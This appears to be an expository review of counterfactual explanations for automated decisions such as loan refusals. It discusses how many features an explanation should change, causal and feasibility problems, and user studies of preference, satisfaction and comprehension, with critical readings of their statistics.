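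To find the SEV, a program tests each feature alone, then every pair, and so on. Three features have eight combinations, but 20 have more than a million. The search is usually fast because it can stop early. Sun and colleagues found that many common models have low SEVs even when they use a lot of features. They also trained models with a penalty for high SEVs and obtained sparser explanations without losing accuracy. A bank may therefore be able to give short and accurate explanations without simplifying its model, although each explanation covers only one applicant's decision.

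A low SEV can still involve a large change. If the typical case in the worked example is higher by (3, 2, 2, 1), the SEV is 2 and the changes add up to 5. If it is higher by (8, 2, 2, 1), the SEV falls to 1, but that one change is 8. Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024) describe this trade-off in *Improving Decision Sparsity* and give the example of a 21-year-old with three years of credit history who might be told that 15 years would have changed the decision. This explanation changes only one feature and is true of the model, but the applicant would have needed credit since the age of six.

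They propose several remedies. One divides the approved applicants into groups and uses the typical member of the nearest group. Another shifts the typical values slightly when this reduces the number of changes. A third, for decision trees, looks for the smallest number of questions in the tree that the applicant would have to answer differently. In a credit example, the original method changed three features, the version with shifted values changed two, and the tree version changed one.

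The tree version's single change was also small, raising the share of the applicant's credit accounts with no late payments from 90 to 100 per cent. This change does well on both sparsity and proximity, but the applicant can't undo a late payment and would have to wait for it to drop off her record.

### Impossible cases and fragile changes

Laugel and colleagues accept that their counterfactuals may be unrealistic, because they want to explain the model whether or not its behavior makes sense. When they changed a picture of a 9 until a model read it as an 8, they thought a person would probably still see a 9 with some noise. Such an example can help an engineer understand the model's weaknesses, but an applicant who wants to know what to do next needs a case that could exist.

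Recent work still has to deal with this problem. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026), which builds on DiCE, describes proximity as something a counterfactual must have and sparsity as something designers often want. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable*, also from 2026, presents a method for graphs, such as molecules, whose atoms and bonds have to obey the rules of chemistry. The method has a setting that trades sparsity against the chance of getting the desired decision. It measures sparsity separately for added or removed bonds, changed types of atom and changed types of bond. For the first of these, the formula is

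edge sparsity = 1 − (bonds added or removed) / (original bonds)

A molecule with 20 bonds that loses one and gains another scores 1 − 2/20, or 0.9. (A score below 0 counts as 0.)

The paper pairs these scores with a test of whether the change depends on a quirk of one model. It trains a second model separately and calculates the share of successful changes that also flip the second model's decision. Swapping a single atom can score almost perfectly on sparsity and still fail this test. Brughmans and colleagues compared two models and found the same weakness in sparse counterfactuals for tabular data. A designer who reports only the number of changes would miss this weakness.

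A counterfactual can also fail to account for how one feature affects another. Mothilal and colleagues applied DiCE to a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. One counterfactual changed a single 22-year-old with a high school education into a married 22-year-old who had finished professional school and worked 57 hours a week. They checked the results against two rules, that a higher degree takes time and that nobody loses a degree. More than a third of the counterfactuals that changed education broke at least one of these rules.

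Wachter and colleagues defend ignoring causal links between features. Accurate causal models are hard to build and explain, and counterfactuals can help people find mistakes in their records. If a clerk typed Alice's income wrongly, correcting it wouldn't change anything else in her file, so treating the features as independent makes sense in that case.

It makes less sense for advice. In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) separate the question of what profile would have got the loan from the question of what actions would have led to that profile. They found that the vast majority of methods answer only the first. To answer the second, a designer needs to know how the features affect each other, and data about past applicants alone can't establish that.

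Causal links between features also change what sparsity means. Suppose that in the worked example, raising the first feature by one unit also raises the second by half a unit. Raising the first by 2.8 then raises the second by 1.4, and the two changes together earn the 7 points. L0 is 2 because both features change, although the applicant acted only on the first. The counterfactual with an L0 of 1, which raises the first feature by 3.5 and leaves the second unchanged, is impossible.

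The link could work against Alice. The quickest way for her to earn $35,000 may be to change employers, but that would reset her years in her current job to zero. If the model uses that feature, the bank could refuse her again even though she had made the one change its explanation described.

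## User studies of how many features a counterfactual should change

Some programs minimise the number of features a counterfactual changes, but researchers can learn whether people want this only by showing them counterfactuals with different numbers of changes, and few have. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, surveyed 100 methods for generating counterfactuals and reported that researchers had tested only 21 per cent of them on users. The paper also gives the number as 25 of the 100 methods, and the 21 per cent seems to be those 25 as a share of all 117 papers in the survey. Only seven papers compared one method with another in a user study.

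Keane and colleagues found that researchers justified sparsity by intuition, sometimes with a passing reference to the limits of working memory, visual memory or category learning. Most didn't say how many changes a good counterfactual should have. Of the few who did, some recommended one or two changes and others between 8 and 30. The user studies that had shown a general benefit from counterfactuals didn't help settle this, because they all used counterfactuals with a single change.

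Keane and colleagues expect the best number of features to change to differ between tables, texts and images, especially if people group features into chunks. They still suggest that researchers use a low number for now, because a strict standard makes it easier to tell good methods from bad ones. This is a sensible reason for choosing a benchmark, but it isn't evidence about what people understand.

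### One, two or three features

According to Keane and colleagues, a group at the University of Ulm ran the first direct tests, in which people rated counterfactuals with two or three changes much higher than those with one. Keane and colleagues give no figures for the difference, but cite two papers from 2020. In *Evaluating Explainable Artifical Intelligence*, Förster, Klier and colleagues (2020) asked 164 people to evaluate contrastive explanations produced by several methods. Its abstract names concreteness, coherence and relevance as the decisive qualities. The other paper appears to be *Fostering Human Agency*, whose abstract describes a process for designing explanation systems around their users. Neither abstract mentions the number of changes.

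People may have preferred two or three changes because those counterfactuals were more coherent. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan if she had worked 20 more hours a week on the same income. Adding a higher income makes the explanation longer but also easier to believe. *Capturing Users' Reality*, a later paper from the Ulm group, presents a method for generating coherent counterfactuals. If people liked the coherence, adding an unrelated second change wouldn't have the same benefit.

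*An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, a 2024 study by Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, showed 280 people explanations of a neural network that classified the credit risk of applicants in a German dataset. The paper describes the presumption that shorter explanations are easier to understand as widely established and, like Verma and colleagues, cites Miller's review for it.

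The explanations came in three forms. Plain explanations listed the most important features, and counterfactuals described what would have changed the prediction. The researchers wrote the third form, "even if" explanations, by hand and made them deliberately more complicated. Each person rated eight explanations, all of the same form. The table combines all three forms.

| Features in the explanation | Rated understandable | Rated detailed enough |
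|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 75% | About 35% |
| 2 | Over 80% | About 50% |
| 3 | Over 80%, but slightly lower than for 2 | About 60% |

Liedeker and colleagues see a "sweet spot" at two features for understandability. Ratings of detail were still rising at three features, where about 40 per cent of people did not say they had enough detail. A designer who wants to give people enough detail therefore has reason to try four or five features, which the study didn't include.

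There was no sweet spot for counterfactuals alone, which people rated about equally understandable with one, two or three features. Plain explanations became more understandable as the number of features rose, while "even if" explanations became less so. A bank therefore has no reason, based on this study, to expect Alice to find a counterfactual with two changes clearer than one with a single change, or the reverse.

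Combining the three forms may also have exaggerated the benefit of detail. An "even if" explanation needs at least two features, and the paper's chart of each form and number of features shows no one-feature version. More than half of people thought the "even if" explanations had enough detail, compared with about 40 per cent for the other two forms. So only the two- and three-feature groups included the form that people most often thought had enough detail.

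The percentages for understandability are also hard to reconcile. When the researchers separated the explanations by both form and number of features, only about 75 per cent of people found even the best combinations understandable. An average can't be higher than all the values it combines, so the combined figures of over 80 per cent must come from a different calculation, perhaps one that treats "I don't know" answers differently. The pattern across one, two and three features may still be right, but the exact percentages are doubtful.

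Liedeker and colleagues asked participants whether the explanations were understandable, but didn't test whether participants had understood them. Someone who reads "If you had asked for a smaller loan, you would have been a good risk" can understand the sentence and still not know how the model would treat anyone else.

### Three features or six

Alice's longer explanation has five changes, more than Liedeker and colleagues tested. Only one study in this section, *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021), deliberately varied the number of features beyond three. It compared explanations with three features to explanations with six.

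The researchers used choice-based conjoint analysis, a market research method in which people choose between products that differ in several ways at once. Here, people chose between two explanations, one a counterfactual and the other a ranked list of important features. One explanation had three features and the other had six. They also differed in whether the features were specific, such as a visit to a particular basketball site, or general, such as an interest in sports websites. Varying the combinations let the researchers estimate how much each property contributed to people's choices.

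The analysis gives each property a score, called a part-worth. In the first study, which had 216 participants, the scores for refused loans were 0.461 for six features and −0.461 for three. In the standard model for such data, the difference between two scores determines the odds of choosing one explanation over the other if they are otherwise alike:

odds = e^(0.461 − (−0.461)) = e^0.922 ≈ 2.5

An average participant would therefore choose the six-feature explanation about 72 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives about 66 per cent for explanations of why someone saw a particular advertisement.

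A second study, with 960 people, covered approved and refused applications for mortgages and for small loans to buy a laptop. People again preferred six features, except when the bank refused a laptop loan, where the difference could have been due to chance. The small sum can't fully explain this exception, because people preferred six features when the bank approved a laptop loan. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were no more likely to choose the longer explanations.

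Ramon and colleagues expected the preference to reverse eventually, citing the limit of about seven items in short-term memory. Their results can't show where that happens, because people who prefer six features to three could like four, five, six or more best.

The preference for six features also comes from pooling counterfactuals with ranked lists of important features. A bank can cut a ranked list from six features to three without making the remaining three less important, but if it cuts three changes from a counterfactual, it may have to make the others larger. A person choosing between the two counterfactuals would then be weighing the size of the changes as well as their number.

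Participants were also imagining themselves in a fictional person's place when they decided which explanation they would prefer. Someone whose own loan application has just been rejected may have more or less patience for detail. The study is still the best evidence on whether people would object to a list as long as Alice's, and it suggests that most wouldn't.

### Counting changes and predicting ratings

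Designers often score a counterfactual's quality by how many features it changes. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this score predicts what people think of an explanation. The researchers used CFproto, which pulls counterfactuals towards typical cases, to generate 85 counterfactuals about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Each of 167 people rated 12 of them for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, so each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings.

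Across all 85 counterfactuals, the number of changes had almost no relation to the average rating. The correlation was between −0.1 and 0.1, so the number of changes accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in average ratings. The total size of the changes predicted ratings no better.

The results differed between datasets. For mushrooms, several measures, including the number of changes, had moderate to strong negative correlations with people's ratings of detail and satisfaction. The researchers concluded that people preferred fewer and smaller changes in this dataset. The correlations were weak for heart disease and mostly positive for obesity, where people tended to give higher ratings to counterfactuals that changed more of the features important to the model.

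The conclusion about mushrooms may be backwards. On the questionnaire, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", so a low number was a good rating. The paper doesn't say that the researchers reversed the scores before calculating the correlations. Suppose a counterfactual with one change averaged 2.4 for satisfaction and one with five changes averaged 1.9. People would have been more satisfied with five changes, but the correlation between the number of changes and the rating would be negative.

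The paper contains clues in both directions:

- **Average ratings:** Understandability averaged 1.87, the lowest of the five ratings. If the researchers had reversed the scale, this would mean that people found most of the explanations hard to understand, which is unlikely given the 2024 results. The averages, at least, seem to use the original scale.
- **Detail:** If the researchers' reading is right, people felt that counterfactuals about mushrooms with more changes were less sufficiently detailed. In 2024, people had said the opposite about explanations with more features.
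- **Trust score:** This measure is higher when a counterfactual lies closer to real cases with the desired outcome than to cases with any other outcome. It correlated positively with the ratings overall (r = 0.31). On the original scale, that would mean people disliked counterfactuals that were more typical of the desired outcome, which would be surprising.

The first two clues suggest people wanted more changes to the mushrooms, and the third suggests they wanted fewer. Until the researchers say how they coded the ratings, designers shouldn't cite the mushroom result as evidence for or against sparsity. The coding matters little for the overall result, since reversing the scale would change only the sign of a correlation that was close to zero.

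The number of changes may matter even if the correlation is weak. The researchers calculated that their samples for each dataset could reliably detect only strong correlations, of about 0.5 or more. A correlation could also miss a preference that rises and then falls, for instance if people liked three changes better than either one or six.

Liedeker and colleagues tried to predict the ratings from the number of changes and six other common measures, testing all 127 possible combinations with several kinds of statistical model. Even the most successful kind usually did worse than guessing the average rating every time.

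The five ratings were also closely related, and a single underlying score accounted for 74 per cent of their variation. People who liked a counterfactual also tended to call it accurate, plausible, detailed and understandable, so the understandability rating may reflect general approval of the explanation as much as its clarity.

Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, asked people directly whether explanations were too simple or too complex. They analysed 196 people's ratings of 30 counterfactuals. In one, a 31-year-old woman with a high school education would need a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Domnich, Välja and colleagues) explains that the researchers wrote some of the 30 to differ in length and in the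 number of recommendations. Others differed in feasibility, fairness or consistency, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the number of changes.

Domnich and colleagues predicted people's satisfaction with counterfactual explanations from their ratings of seven qualities. People rated complexity from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex), with 0 as ideal, and most other qualities from 1 to 6. The model multiplied each rating by a coefficient and added the results, and it explained about 76 per cent of the variation in satisfaction. Feasibility, meaning how realistic the changes were, had a coefficient of 0.36, as did trust that the changes would work. The coefficient for complexity was only 0.08. Moving from "too simple" to "too complex" would raise predicted satisfaction by 4 × 0.08, or 0.32 points, while moving from the lowest feasibility to the highest would raise it by 5 × 0.36, or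 1.8 points.

Domnich and colleagues conclude that more detail doesn't necessarily make people less satisfied. That is fair, but the small coefficient understates how much complexity could matter, because the ideal complexity rating was in the middle of the scale. If satisfaction averaged 2 for explanations that were too simple, 5 for those that were about right and 2 for those that were too complex, the best straight line through the three averages would have a coefficient of zero, even though complexity made a difference of three points. The study's charts show something like this, with high satisfaction mostly near the ideal and low satisfaction more common at the extremes. Domnich and colleagues don't report how much worse the predictions would be without the complexity rating.

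Participants rated the average counterfactual slightly too simple, at −0.26. The one they found most complex averaged only 0.84, so the study can't show how people react to an explanation that most of them find far too long. Expertise might also matter, since rating patterns differed with participants' medical background and machine learning experience. Domnich and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Barbu and colleagues in which doctors preferred the explanations with the most causes. Researchers who shorten explanations for clinicians, such as those who developed the breast cancer method, may therefore be removing information that clinicians want.

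Feasibility and trust may also help explain why the number of changes predicts satisfaction so poorly. Alice might be happier with five changes she could make this year than with one she could never make, but a program that only counts changes would score the impossible one as better.

### Tests of what people learned

These ratings don't measure whether people understood the model. The studies that tested performance didn't vary the number of changes by itself, but some of their results are still relevant.

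Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, come closest to doing so. Participants played a game in which they fed a pack of aliens leaves from five plants. The pack grew or shrank depending on its diet. Growth depended on the amount of plant 2, but only if the diet also included one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. The other two plants made no difference.

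The game had 12 rounds, and after every two, players saw counterfactuals showing what they should have chosen. Half the players received the closest counterfactual, which changed their choice as little as possible. The others received a plausible one, which had to match an example in the model's training data and therefore often differed more from their choice.

Suppose a player chose three leaves of plant 2 and five of plant 4. The closest counterfactual might change only plant 4, reducing it to two leaves, which would show the player exactly what had gone wrong. A counterfactual from the training data might also change plants 1 and 3, and the player couldn't tell that those changes were irrelevant.

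Among the 74 players whose data Kuhl and colleagues analysed, those given the closest counterfactuals had significantly larger packs in the last two rounds than those given plausible ones. The researchers had expected the plausible counterfactuals to help more. The result is evidence that counterfactuals with small changes can help people perform better, but not necessarily that those with few changes do, since the researchers didn't vary the number of changed plants separately from the total distance.

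The players with the closest counterfactuals were no better at identifying which plants mattered. On average, they correctly classified 2.9 of the five plants as relevant or irrelevant, compared with 3.2 for the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Random answers would average 2.5. Players could also build up a large pack by copying the suggested diets without knowing why they worked, so the closest counterfactuals may have been better advice without improving players' understanding. The two groups rated the explanations similarly useful, so a designer who relied on ratings would have missed the difference in performance.

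Alice's bank could also give her more information without mentioning more features. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compared counterfactuals that gave a single value for each feature with counterfactuals that gave a range. In one example, the single value was an income of $854 and the range was $412 to $1,013. Any application within all the ranges was certain to succeed.

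The 252 participants answered 12 questions about a model that approved or rejected loans. They had to identify a change that would get an application approved, predict the decision on a new application, and say which feature of an approved application was closest to causing a rejection. Participants shown ranges answered 9.2 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.5 for those shown single values, and were no slower. The explanation's format (table, text or diagram) had no clear effect on scores, although people were faster with diagrams than with text.

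The questions somewhat favoured the ranges, because people could check whether a new application fell inside a range but had to guess how far it could differ from a single value. Many of those given single values said they judged by how close the numbers looked. They may have fully understood the explanation and still lacked the information to answer. The questions were realistic, though, since Alice would have the same difficulty if her income rose to just below the figure in her letter.

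In this study, people with ranges understood the system better, and they also said that they understood it better and were more satisfied. However, people's ratings of their own understanding and their confidence in their answers together explained only 24 per cent of the variation in their scores. A bank would therefore learn much more about whether Alice understood her letter by giving her a few questions to answer than by asking her whether she had understood it.

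*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) also tested ranges, with a less encouraging result. Its 236 participants estimated house prices with help from a model. Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw one of three explanations: the importance of each feature, a counterfactual with single values, or a counterfactual with ranges. People with ranges made more accurate estimates than people with no explanation, but the differences between the three kinds of explanation weren't statistically significant. The paper nevertheless describes the first result as clear evidence that ranges are superior.

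Accurate estimates also don't show that people understood the model. Participants could see its prediction while they made their estimates, and they generally made smaller errors when they let the model decide than when they relied on themselves. Those with ranges were also more willing to let the model decide, so they may simply have followed its predictions more closely. The next part of the study was a better test of comprehension. People saw new houses and had to guess, without any help, what the model would predict, and no group did significantly better than another.

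The two studies of ranges can both be right. VanNostrand and colleagues let people consult an explanation while they answered questions about the same application or a similar one. Röber and colleagues tested what people had learned about the model after the explanations were taken away. Alice could use a range in her letter to judge her next application without learning how the bank would treat someone else's.

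VanNostrand and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Bove and colleagues in which people who received several counterfactuals for a loan application understood the model better than people who received one, both in tests and by their own ratings. This suggests that Alice's bank could help her by giving her both explanations instead of choosing one.

People don't seem to aim for the smallest change when they create counterfactuals. Röber and colleagues report that Delaney and colleagues (2023) asked people to make counterfactuals for images, and that people made broader changes, closer to a typical example of the other category. For instance, someone asked to turn a picture of a 9 into an 8 might draw a full second loop, whereas a program might alter just enough pixels to change the model's answer. But we can't infer from this how many features a counterfactual for tabular loan data should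 change, because a person who draws one loop changes many pixels and probably thinks of it as a single change.

Since people differ in what they want, a designer might let them set the limits themselves. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 64 people. One group could tell the program which features to leave unchanged and how much weight to give the others. For a second group, the program varied these settings at random, and for a third it kept them fixed. Everyone could generate as many new sets of counterfactuals as they liked.

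Control over the settings changed how people explored, but not how well they did on a test of understanding or how satisfied they were. People who controlled the settings reported the most mental effort and frustration, and people with fixed settings were the most likely to say they had understood. With only about 21 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but it doesn't support the idea that people will understand a model better if they can choose which features its counterfactuals change.

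Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, had more success with a method that builds counterfactuals around people's feedback. In a version of the alien game, it led to better performance, comprehension and satisfaction than DiCE, which offers several varied counterfactuals. The two methods also search for counterfactuals differently, so the feedback may not explain the advantage. Alice may still want to rule out changes she can't make, such as moving to a better-paid job while she is caring for a parent. She would then get advice she could follow, even if it taught her nothing more about the model.
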